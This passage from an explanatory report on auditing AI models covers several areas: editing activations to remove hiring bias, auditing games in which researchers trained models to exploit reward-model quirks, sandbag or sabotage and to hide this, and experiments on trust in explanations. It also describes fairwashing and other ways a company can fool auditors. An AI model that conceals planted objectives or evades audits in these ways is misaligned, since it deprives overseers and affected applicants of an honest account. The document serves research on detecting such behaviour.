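The two versions are now identical, so later layers cannot distinguish them. The edit moved each point only along the race direction, so it preserved whatever the model had encoded at right angles to that direction, such as the candidate's qualifications. In general, an activation v becomes v − (v·u − b)u, where v·u is its position along the direction u. Karvonen and Marks apply this edit for both race and gender, at every layer and every token. They also adjust for some of the numbers in an activation varying much more than others. The example doesn't need this adjustment because it assumes that its two numbers vary equally.

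Real activations don't match this neatly after the edit. If the second name had produced (2, 0), the edit would have given (3.84, 1.38), leaving a difference between the versions that later layers could still use. The edit also removes any other difference that lies along u. If several more years of experience moved an activation by (1.6, 1.2), which is two steps along u, the edit would remove that difference too.

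With the realistic prompts, the edit cut the gaps to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 points in all of them. The error bars are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the runs with the four instructions as independent although they all used the same résumés. But a drop from 11 points is large enough that it would still be clear with wider error bars.

The edit also worked on material quite unlike the short, machine-written scenarios that supplied the directions. In one experiment, the researchers removed names from the résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates linked to Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. The edit greatly reduced this gap too, which deleting names could not have done. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that the colleges differ in more than race,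 but a race direction from unrelated texts would be unlikely to remove a preference based on something else.

Removing the bias had side effects. The table shows each model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and the share of all candidates it would select for an interview in the realistic setting.

| Model | MMLU before edit | MMLU after | Interview rate before edit | Interview rate after |
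|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias. That probably doesn't fully explain the change for Gemma-3 12B. If the groups are the same size, closing a 12-point gap by raising White candidates to the level of Black candidates would add 6 points to the average. Closing an equally large gender gap the same way would add another 6, for a total of 12, but the average rose by 13.5. An employer who used this edit would screen candidates more fairly but also pass a quarter more people, and would have to decide whether to tighten the standard again. In the simple prompts, where there was little bias to correct, no model's interview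 rate changed by more than 1.8 points.

### Looking for a flaw that nobody has named

Karvonen and Marks could compute a race direction because they already suspected racial bias, but auditors often don't know what flaw to look for. Researchers study that situation with auditing games, in which one group plants a flaw in a model and another group tries to find it without being told what it is.

The best-known game comes from Samuel Marks and colleagues' *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores answers roughly as human raters would. Reward models have quirks, and a language model can learn to exploit them. Marks's team gave a model invented documents describing about fifty such quirks, including higher scores for needless decimal points and for film recommendations. They then trained it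 to exploit the quirks and to hide this. The planted objective was to get high scores from the reward model, whether or not that served the user. Three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the objective.

Four teams are too few to show what any one tool contributed. Auditors vary in skill, and nobody can play again after learning the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), researchers therefore had AI agents play the same game many times. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use tools for reading its internals found the objective in 13% of runs. Agents tended to fix on an early guess, and pooling the findings of many parallel agents raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers describe the internal tools and the training-data search as key to winning. Casper and colleagues class training data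 as outside-the-box access, so access to internals doesn't account for all of the agents' success. The researchers had also developed the agents on this same game, which may have inflated the success rates.

Later that year, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. After being trained to conceal its secret, the model almost never revealed it, even when the AI agent questioning it already knew the secret. The researchers also had the model write the user's next message or complete a sentence about why "the assistant" behaves strangely. These methods had drawn out relevant information from the original model in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts, respectively, but they drew out almost none from the replica.

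The researchers found a trace in the replica's internals using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many "features", only a few of which are active at a time. People or other models then label each feature based on the texts that activate it. One of the twenty most active features switched on when the model slipped in a country's population, added a pointless decimal or recommended a film. It also switched on for the training documents that described these quirks.

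But the researchers knew what they were looking for. In the original Llama model, the same feature responds mostly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms. An auditor who saw it activate on a film recommendation might have thought the tool was broken. The researchers did not run a new game with the replica, and they are unsure whether the feature would have led a team to the answer.

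A feature's label is somebody's interpretation of a pattern, and many features respond to several unrelated things. In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) worry about "explanation theater", meaning compelling accounts of a model's workings that fail under scrutiny. They raise this worry as supporters of the field who want audits, certification and insurance to rest on evidence from internals. The usual safeguard is to intervene on the feature. If suppressing a supposed surname feature makes no difference to loan decisions, the label is wrong or the feature doesn't affect those decisions.

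### Fifty-six planted flaws

Sheshadri also led a much larger comparison, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), in which the researchers planted fourteen behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. The behaviours included flattering users, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, making up citations, and arguing against AI regulation when a specific law came up. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and used two methods of training the model not to confess, which produced 56 models in total.

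The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model sixteen times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

Its best tools were three black-box methods, which don't use the model's internals but require more control over the input than a chat window gives. In text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text outside the usual chat format. In the second method, the model writes the user's next message. In the third, prefilling, the model must begin its answer with words the auditor chose. On their own, these tools were no better than chat, partly because the agent used them badly. It never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When a helper model wrote a wide variety of prompts for each tool, success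 rose to 58.0% for text completion, 53.2% for writing the user's message and 51.6% for prefilling.

The results from the five tools that used internals depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. It barely changed on models that had learned from conversations and had the same weaker training. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did three to four points worse with these tools than without them. One tool, which pushed the activations in a direction meant to make the model honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. The models "confessed" to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

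Internal tools helped the agent with some models but not others. With chat alone, the agent noticed one model's hostility to AI regulation in 1 run out of 16. With a sparse autoencoder, it noticed in 8, because features about governance and regulation prompted it to ask about policy. With text completion using the helper's prompts, it noticed in 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everybody else normally. None of the internal tools helped the agent detect this. But when the model had to write the user's side of the conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent detected the behaviour in 14 or 15 runs out of 16, depending on how the researchers had planted it. A third model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. The autoencoder turned up features about competitive programming,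 but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles.

This is evidence against assuming that an audit is stronger because it is white-box. It is weaker evidence against granting white-box access, since an auditor who has the weights can also use text completion and prefilling. The agent was also a small model on a short budget, and Sheshadri and colleagues think that better agents may use the same tools more effectively. They also cite a contrasting result from an auditing game by Jordan Taylor and colleagues (2025), in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

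It is uncertain how far these results carry over to flaws that nobody planted. Training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of its internals in a way that is fairly easy to interpret, so planted flaws may be easier to find there than flaws that emerge from ordinary training. In *AuditBench*, success varied with how the flaws were planted. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group a lending model would resemble if its bias came from ordinary training.

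*AuditBench* also cannot be used to measure false alarms, because every model in it has a flaw. A test at Anthropic did include clean models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave five models to a human working with an automated auditing agent. The pair identified all three that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The test covered only five models, however, and the saboteurs had no training in concealment.

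### Bias that stays inside

An auditor who finds a difference between groups in a model's internals still has to check whether it affects anyone. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for such differences in three small open models, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They computed an "expertise" direction by taking the average activation for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracting the average for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic." The model's expertise score for the user is how far an activation lies along that direction.

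They then asked the models 2,000 work-related questions from twenty occupations, adding a remark such as "I'm a woman" or "I'm low income". These remarks should not affect how expert the user seems, but they changed the scores. Gemma-2-2B gave higher scores to White and Black users than to Hispanic and Asian users, while Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to low-income, Hispanic and Black users. The difficulty of the language in the answers varied with income but hardly with race or gender. It is unclear how reliable the racial differences in scores are. Fuentes and Mueller treat them as real in their main argument, but in the caption to their results chart they report no significant differences by race or gender. They may mean only differences in the language of the answers.

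Fuentes and Mueller found a similar split in a hiring task based on the résumés that Karvonen and Marks had used. The expertise scores differed between demographic groups, but the hiring rates did not differ significantly. They conclude that tests of behaviour can underestimate bias. Part of their evidence is that the expertise direction affects decisions. Gemma-2-2B's answer was normally yes for 49.6% of candidates, but this rose to 74.6% when they pushed its activations towards expertise and fell to 24.8% when they pushed them the other way.

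That shows a big enough push along the direction changes decisions. The differences between groups may be much smaller than the push, and too small to change decisions. The direction's label is also doubtful in places. In Llama-3-8B, the candidates the model rejected often had higher "expertise" scores than those it accepted, which Fuentes and Mueller attribute to the model giving more weight to qualities such as teamwork.

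The evidence that hiring was unbiased is also weaker than it looks. Arcuschin and colleagues' calculation for their own tests implies that 111 pairs of résumés would reliably reveal only a gap of about 12 points or more, if a fifth of the decisions flipped. Using several pairs per résumé would make smaller gaps detectable. Even so, a five-point gap like the bank's could easily have gone unnoticed, in which case the bias was in the model's decisions as well as its internals.

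An internal difference with no present effect would still be worth knowing about if it warned of a later one. Karvonen and Marks tried to find such a warning in their hiring study, where the models looked fair until the prompt mentioned a real company. In models that later showed more bias, they found more features related to race and gender influencing the decision, even in the simple prompts. But they had only a few models and many ways to run the analysis, and their attempts to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail gave inconsistent results. They present the idea as a direction for further research. Until someone makes it work, an auditor who finds a surname gap in the activations has little more than a reason to run more swap tests in more realistic prompts.

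### What it costs

Searching a model's internals takes a lot of computing and expert labour, which Sengupta and colleagues list among the main obstacles. They add that some standard methods do not yet scale to the largest models. In *AuditBench*, the raw output of the tools for examining the internals was too long and noisy for the agent to use until the researchers had put it through several rounds of filtering. Anthropic built its auditing agents partly because human audits take so much of its researchers' time.

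Editing out a known bias takes much less work. It requires a set of matched texts to find the bias's direction, then a small subtraction at each layer. If the bank runs an open-weight model and a swap test has shown that surnames affect its decisions, an engineer could compute a surname direction, edit it out, and run the swap test again. The engineer should also check how many applicants the model now approves and whether it still responds to bad debts. Anyone who has the weights can also use this method to increase a bias.

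## Experiments with people who read explanations and reasoning

An engineer can run a swap test or edit a model's internals without reading its reasoning. Loan officers, applicants and officials usually have only text to rely on, so the value of showing them the reasoning depends on what they do with it. In most experiments, explanations made people more likely to agree with a system but not much better at catching its mistakes. Fewer experiments have used chains of thought, and their results are less clear.

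Researchers measure at least four outcomes, and an explanation can improve one without changing the others. Suppose the bank shows a loan officer the model's reasoning about the electrician. His trust is how far he says he would rely on the model. His understanding is whether he can predict what the model would do with a different application, or tell which part of this one mattered. Agreement means he follows the recommendation. Catching errors means he overrides bad recommendations without also overriding good ones, so an officer who follows every recommendation catches no errors.

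### Apartment prices with the formula on view

The best-known early experiments used simple formulas, well before reasoning models existed. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) asked 3,800 online workers to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Some workers saw how the model computed its price, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom, while others saw only the price. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, but both versions gave the same price for nearly every apartment, so differences in the workers' behaviour came from the presentation.

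In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-factor formula understood the model better. Their guesses of its price for a new apartment were closer by about 0.9 standard deviations (a rough conversion from the published test statistic). But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the prices from the eight-factor version, even though copying the model would have improved their price estimates for ordinary apartments. They reported slightly more confidence in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but a second experiment did not reproduce that difference.

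The researchers included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the formula badly overpriced, to see whether people would catch the mistake. People who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who could not. By the same rough conversion, the difference was 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second, which had 750 new participants and lower prices.

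Poursabzi-Sangdeh's team suspected that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd apartment. In a third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. It also disappeared in a fourth, where participants were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Both remedies would cost a bank little money. Loan officers could record their own judgment before they see the model's prediction. A warning is harder to arrange because somebody has to know which applications are unusual.

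People understand even simple models less well when there is too much to follow. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out what simple models would predict, and their accuracy fell as the number of operations grew.

### When agreeing is the right answer

Some earlier studies had concluded that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the software in those studies was more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it more often would also make them more accurate. In two studies on spotting fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% and 55% of the time, and the software was right about 87% and 86% of the time. With the software's help, people were right about 74% of the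 time in both studies, less often than the software alone.

Bansal's team therefore chose tasks at which people and software were about equally good. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The team recruited 1,626 people and, after screening some out, had about 100 in each group. One group worked alone, and another saw the software's answer with its confidence as a percentage. The remaining groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted phrases for the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions.

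On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the software 84%. People who saw the software's answer and confidence score reached 89%. Those who also saw highlighted words reached 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No kind of explanation significantly beat the confidence score on any of the three tasks.

The averages combine two effects that roughly cancelled out. Explanations of the software's answer raised people's accuracy when that answer was right. When the answer was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy on the beer reviews and the logic questions but raised it by about 5% on the book reviews, possibly because most people could see those mistakes for themselves. Participants still liked the better explanations. On the beer reviews, 70% of those shown phrases picked by an expert called the software's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw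 only the confidence score.

### Lay readers of chains of thought

The highlights in Bansal's study were a separate program's estimate of which words had mattered. A chain of thought reads more like a colleague's working, which might make it easier to check or more persuasive. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this on high-school graduates, using problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that most of them could not solve. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

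The experiment had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer, one saw the raw chain of thought, and one saw a summary of it. For the other two groups, a second model wrote an explanation afterwards. The explanation argued for the answer in one group and both for and against it in the other.

| What readers saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
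| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Raw chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who read the raw chain of thought accepted wrong answers as often as people who saw no reasoning, and they accepted many more right ones. They told right answers from wrong ones as well as readers of the two-sided explanation did. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that chains of thought made people accept answers whether or not they were right, and that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell the difference.

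The groups were too small for firm conclusions. With about 100 right and 100 wrong answers per group, two groups have to differ by roughly 14 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation, and by more if some participants were more trusting than others. The 15-point rise in right answers accepted with the chain of thought barely passes that threshold, and the seven-point drop in wrong answers accepted with the two-sided explanation is below it. Customers of the large American companies can get only the summary. Its acceptance rate for right answers was between those for the answer alone and the raw text, but none of its differences from either is large enough to rely on.

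There is better evidence that convincing text can mislead. When readers said a chain of thought had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged only 56% correctly. When they said it had not helped, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. These are correlations, but they suggest that readers' sense of understanding is a poor guide to whether an answer is right. Readers also rated the one-sided argument most helpful (83%), though it was written by a model that had not produced the answer. They rated the raw chain of thought least helpful (57%).

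People can feel that they understand a chain of thought when they don't. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), participants read chains of thought about school arithmetic and had to pick which of four earlier steps had influenced a later one. The correct answer was the step whose removal changed what the model wrote. The researchers concluded that readers misjudge how the steps depend on one another. The test is especially relevant to the loan officer, who will naturally assume that a remark about irregular income led to the refusal that follows it.

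### Noticing that something is missing

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied which kinds of flaw people notice in an AI's reasoning. Each of 800 online workers read one moral scenario with a picture, along with an AI's verdict and reasoning. Some participants saw the reasoning intact. For the others, the researchers had removed an important step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar scenarios.

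Readers reported an error in 69% of the texts with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invention, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They reported an error in 16% of the sound texts, so a missing step raised the rate by about 24 points. People who missed an error agreed with the verdict and trusted the system about as much as people who had read sound reasoning.

In the study by Park's team, readers' trust correlated closely with their agreement with the verdict (0.82), but it also fell by about a point on a seven-point scale when the reasoning contained a contradiction or fabrication. The team's description of readers as basing trust on agreement, regardless of flaws in the reasoning, is therefore too strong.

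Confident wording made people less likely to report errors. When texts used phrases such as "without doubt", 41% reported an error, compared with 47% for neutral wording and 50% for hedged wording. Agreement and trust hardly changed. The averages probably include texts without errors, because they are too low to cover only the flawed ones, so part of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms.

Readers' difficulty in spotting omissions matters most for hidden bias, because a bias that the model's reasoning never mentions is an omission. The loan officer is also in a harder position than Park's readers, who had the scenario in front of them and could in principle work out what was missing. A sensible paragraph about irregular income gives him no sign that a surname affected the result. He also has a queue of applications and hasn't been asked to look for errors, as Park's readers were.

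AI readers have the same weakness, which is a concern because outside investigators now use models to read transcripts. Six models given the texts caught between 30% and 68% of the omissions, compared with 70% to 94% of the contradictions. In one comparison, the share of omissions caught rose from 31% with a general question about errors to 79% with a list of error types to look for. It reached 90% with a question aimed at omissions, but that question also led to false alarms on half of the sound texts. Park and colleagues did not test whether such a list would also help people.

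All 800 participants saw reasoning of some kind, so the experiment did not test whether people judge better with reasoning than without it. Neither Park's team nor Palod's asked anyone to spot decisions biased against a group. The closest evidence on that task is that people were poor at detecting omissions.

### Doctors and auditors

Professionals might be harder to mislead because they can check an answer against what they know. The recent evidence on this comes largely from medicine. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), doctors and lay people rated explanations from a study of closed models' medical reasoning. Lay people rated all the models' explanations about equally, while doctors distinguished more between them. But the doctors agreed with one another only moderately, and quality ratings don't show whether the raters could tell that an explanation was unfaithful.

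Doctors reasonably want to see the evidence behind a model's conclusion, but seeing it can also make them more likely to accept wrong advice. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), a study of how physicians see AI-assisted diagnosis, found that much of their scepticism came from the models' failure to show how they had gathered evidence. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model's help, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. A supporting citation raised the rate at which physicians who had been wrong took the model's correct advice from 34% to 77%, but it also cut the rate at which physicians resisted wrong advice from 92% to 35%.

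The second drop is far larger than anything in the lay experiments, but it probably overstates the effect of the citations. Participants judged for themselves whether a source supported the answer, and those already inclined to accept an answer may be quicker to see support for it. The result also concerns citations rather than chains of thought. Still, it shows that a wrong answer that looks well sourced can mislead people with medical training.

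Medical knowledge helps a doctor decide whether a diagnosis is right, but knowledge of lending is not enough for an auditor to decide whether a model's stated reasons are faithful. The winning teams in the auditing game described earlier used a range of tools, so their success is weak evidence of how much auditors can learn from reading alone.

### What an explanation is worth

If trust, understanding and agreement can all rise without better decisions, a measure that counts only decisions would be useful. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose one based on decision theory in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. It requires a list of possible actions, the facts the person is unsure of, and a payoff for each combination of the two. The researcher randomly chooses who sees the explanation. The explanation's value is the average payoff of the people who saw it minus the average payoff of those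 who did not.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a loan officer reviews 100 recommendations from an AI model, of which 90 are sound and 10 are faulty. Without seeing the model's reasoning, he accepts 72 of the sound recommendations and 5 of the faulty ones. When he sees the reasoning, he accepts 81 sound ones and 7 faulty ones. The bank gains 1 point for each sound recommendation he accepts, loses 6 for each faulty one he accepts, and scores 0 for each one he overrides.

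- Without the reasoning: (72 × 1 − 5 × 6) / 100 = 0.42 points per application
- With the reasoning: (81 × 1 − 7 × 6) / 100 = 0.39 points per application

Showing him the reasoning lowers the average score by 0.03 points per application, so the bank would do better to hide it. Yet his accuracy has improved, from 77 applications handled correctly (72 sound ones accepted and 5 faulty ones overridden) to 84. If the penalty for a faulty recommendation were only 3 points, the reasoning would instead raise the average by 0.03, from 0.57 to 0.60. The bank therefore cannot determine from a study that reports only accuracy whether showing the reasoning helps or hurts.

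The payoffs also depend on whose interests they represent. The bank loses little by wrongly refusing one electrician, but she may lose her business. Reasoning that makes the officer quicker to accept refusals could benefit the bank and harm the electrician.

Guo and colleagues also calculate how well a perfect reasoner could do with the same information, which shows how much room there was for improvement. They prove that an explanation computed only from the input and output cannot help such a reasoner, who could have worked it out unaided. Such explanations help people only because people overlook things. The proof does not apply to an auditor trying to tell which of two models she is dealing with, because two models can give the same output for the same input and still differ internally.

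When Guo's team applied the measure to Bansal's review tasks, with accuracy as the payoff, the explanations were worth between −0.02 and +0.01. In an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, which people are bad at spotting, highlighting the words that influenced the software's judgment was worth 0.10. But highlighting random words was worth 0.07, and the margins of error overlap, so much of the benefit may not have come from what the explanation conveyed. They also cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), which pooled about 370 results on AI-assisted decisions and found no significant improvement from explanations.

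They then tried the measure on a small audit. They trained two models on online comments, one with toxic comments and one without. A judge had to say whether a model had learned from toxic comments, and scored 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The explanation listed the most important features that a sparse autoencoder had picked out of the model's activations. An explanation with one or two features was worth 0.00, one with three was worth 0.02, one with four 0.03, and one with five 0.04, or about four more correct verdicts in every hundred.

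The judge in this audit was another language model, Qwen3-14B, which the researchers prompted to stand in for a human. By their calculation, a perfect reasoner would have learned nearly everything it needed from three features, so the judge made poor use of the information it had. A trained human auditor might do much better, or might misread the features in ways that Qwen does not. The test shows how to apply the measure to an audit, but it doesn't estimate how much access to internals would help a human auditor.

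### Outside the laboratory

An applicant who contests a refusal, like the electrician, could be better placed to find errors than these participants were. Palod's team deliberately chose problems that people could not check, but the electrician knows her own finances. If the reasoning treats her tax refund as a debt, she will see the mistake faster than an expert could. She also already disagrees with the decision. Park and colleagues found that people who disagreed with a verdict reported more errors, and they suggest that disagreement could signal a need for closer review, though they have not tested this. Her disagreement could also lead her to dismiss accurate reasons.

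The electrician is also worse off than the participants in these experiments in other ways. Bansal's participants were told after every review whether they had been right, so they could learn when the software was unreliable. The electrician sees only one decision, and a loan officer never learns whether an applicant he refused would have repaid. If she spots an error, she still has to persuade the bank to reopen her application, whereas participants who spotted one had finished their task. Brookings' *Explainability won’t save AI*, a policy commentary, argues that users should not be expected to judge whether a system's process is good enough, or to force changes when it is not. It cites a 2020 study of twenty organisations that used explanation tools, most of them mainly to help their own engineers find faults. Few of those explanations reached the people affected.

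A regulator's work is even less like a twenty-minute online task. She may have months to spend on a file, statisticians to help her, and the power to demand more records, so she can follow up a doubtful passage with a swap test instead of guessing. But the company chooses much of what goes into the file, and it may have picked or even designed the explanations to look good. Unlike the researchers, who had planted the errors or knew the right answers, she has no answer key, so if she overlooks a bias, she won't learn of it from the file.

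## How visible reasoning can be misused

A company that chooses which explanations a regulator sees can leave out the awkward ones. Worse, it can construct an explanation that is short, readable and mostly accurate but makes an unfair system look fair, which researchers call fairwashing. Rivals can train their own models on visible reasoning, strangers can find personal data in it, and applicants who learn which factors count can adjust their applications to match. Anyone with a model's weights can also use research on its internals to bias it.

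### Explanations built to look fair

*Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term. The paper describes a hypothetical company facing complaints from people it has turned down. The company keeps its real model secret and offers a surrogate, a simpler model that mostly reproduces the real one's decisions. The surrogates in the paper were short lists of if-then rules. Many such lists match a model about equally well, and some treat two groups more equally than the model does. The researchers wrote software to search for those lists, so that a dishonest company could choose the one that suited it best.

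They tried this on census data with a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000. Its rate of favourable predictions differed by 13 points between men and women. The best rule list agreed with the model in 90.8% of cases and showed a gap of 5.8 points. On criminal records from Florida, the search cut the apparent racial gap from 17 points to 8, but the rules matched the model in only 74.8% of cases. Explaining one decision at a time was easier. For each of the 2,634 women with unfavourable predictions in the census data, the software found rules that gave the same answer and showed no gender gap among similar people.

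A high rate of agreement between a rule list and the model it explains should not reassure an auditor much. If a bank has 500 applicants in each of two groups, a five-point gap in approval rates amounts to 25 decisions in one group. A rule list that reverses those 25 decisions shows no gap and still matches the model for 97.5% of applicants.

The rule lists in the 2019 experiments fitted slightly less well outside the group of complainants they were made for, which might have helped to expose them. But Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that such explanations can also apply to later decisions and to other models, and they expect fairwashing to be difficult to detect in practice.

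An auditor who rejects the company's account and computes her own can also be misled, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019). LIME and SHAP are popular programs that estimate how much each factor mattered by altering an input many times and measuring how the output changes. (The split of the electrician's score at the start is the kind of result SHAP gives.) Many of the altered inputs look unlike any real application, so the researchers could build a system that judged real applicants by gender alone but ignored gender when it detected an artificial input. On a German credit dataset, the top factor in the explanation changed from gender to the size of the loan payments relative to income for 91% of applicants with LIME and 85% with SHAP.

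The deception worked only when the system could distinguish artificial inputs from real ones. Fooling SHAP also changed some of the system's decisions, so the disguised version matched the openly sexist one on only 80% of real applicants. A cruder check, counting approvals by sex, would have exposed either version, because a lender that decides almost entirely by gender approves nearly everyone of one sex and hardly anyone of the other. This is a good reason to count decisions before studying explanations.

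### True explanations, chosen selectively

A lender can also mislead without stating anything false. A counterfactual explanation tells an applicant what would have reversed the decision, and there are usually many, so the lender can choose which one to give. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which a model refuses a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. The model would have approved her if she had earned €28,000 and been a man, or if she had earned €26,000, had a permanent job and been a year older.

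If the lender's policy is to give the explanation with the fewest changes, it should give her the first, which changes two facts rather than three. To avoid mentioning gender, it can claim that it ranks explanations by distance. On a common scale where switching a category counts as 1, the distances are:

- €3,000 more income and a different gender: √(0.3² + 1²) ≈ 1.044
- €1,000 more income, a permanent job and one more year of age: √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) ≈ 1.025

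The second explanation now ranks first. Both ranking rules are reasonable, but it is dishonest to choose between them after seeing which explanation each one puts first.

Hinns and colleagues tested whether an auditor with an imaginary lender's full code could tell that the lender was avoiding explanations that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status. When the lender claimed to rank explanations by distance, the auditor could see that it had passed over better ones. When it claimed to minimise the number of changes, the auditor found no sign of the restriction in the first ten cases, but a check of 100 cases exposed it in eight. In further tests, ordinary randomness in the software often changed the explanations as much as the restriction did. Hinns and colleagues therefore put less faith in detection afterwards than in making lenders commit to a standard, reproducible procedure.

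These experiments used conventional models and computed explanations, but a language model makes it easier to choose a favorable explanation because it can write a different one on each run. Claude Sonnet 4 cited religion in about one in eight of the loan decisions that religion appeared to change. A bank that received an explanation citing religion could run the application again and file one that didn't mention it. The AI company's usage records might show the extra run, if a regulator could obtain them.

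Explanations can also mislead when the model's owner is honest. Some firms use language models to turn SHAP's numbers into prose for customers. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) reports that the language models add plausible but false statements, and that certain input values trigger these statements. Because those values are more common in some social groups, those groups get less accurate explanations. A more faithful model removed that disparity, and withholding attributes such as gender removed most of the other disparities, but neither measure was enough by itself.

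### How auditors can check

All these deceptions are easier when the company controls what the auditor sees. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) consider a company that runs a special interface for audits and connects it to a fair model instead of the one it actually uses. They prove that an auditor who has only that interface cannot detect the switch, however many queries she sends. She needs a second source of information that the company doesn't control.

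For the bank, the second source could be decision letters collected from applicants. The auditor submits the same applications through the audit interface and counts the answers that don't match the letters. Some mismatches will occur even if the company is honest, because her records are imperfect. If she matches records correctly with probability p, and the company has altered a share γ of its answers, the expected mismatch rate is γp + (1 − γ)(1 − p). With p = 0.942, an honest company would produce about 7 mismatches in 127 checks, and one that had altered a tenth of its answers would produce about 19.

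In a test on census data, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues detected manipulation 70% of the time when 127 of the 750 queries were such checks. The auditor must estimate p from outside data, since a company that supplied the figure could pass off its manipulation as ordinary error. A language model's answers also vary by chance, so the auditor would have to measure that variation too. The researchers point to mismatches between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the 2024 European elections. These show why a second source is useful, but they do not prove that TikTok meant to deceive anyone.

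The auditor should also choose her own sample. Work reviewed in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) shows that a company can select cases that look fair yet closely resemble the full, biased data. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) develops a related defence, in which the auditor compares the company's answers with her own knowledge.

A clean audit covers only the cases the auditor checked. In *Fairness Auditing*, Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) calculate how far a company could change its model after an audit without contradicting any answer it gave the auditor. Suppose each of two groups has 500 applicants, and the model approves 60% of the first and 55% of the second. The company could widen the gap by reversing up to 475 decisions, approving the 200 people it refused in the first group and refusing the 275 it approved in the second. If the auditor has recorded 100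 of those decisions, the company could still reverse the other 375, which would widen the gap by 375/500, or 75 percentage points.

This is a worst case, which assumes that the company wants to discriminate as much as possible and can make its model give any answer outside the sample. When Verma and colleagues tested actual models, the gap grew by less than the formula allows, and it grew even less with larger audits. Their calculation also leaves out the obvious defence, which is for auditors to come back later with fresh applications.

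### Training rivals on exposed reasoning

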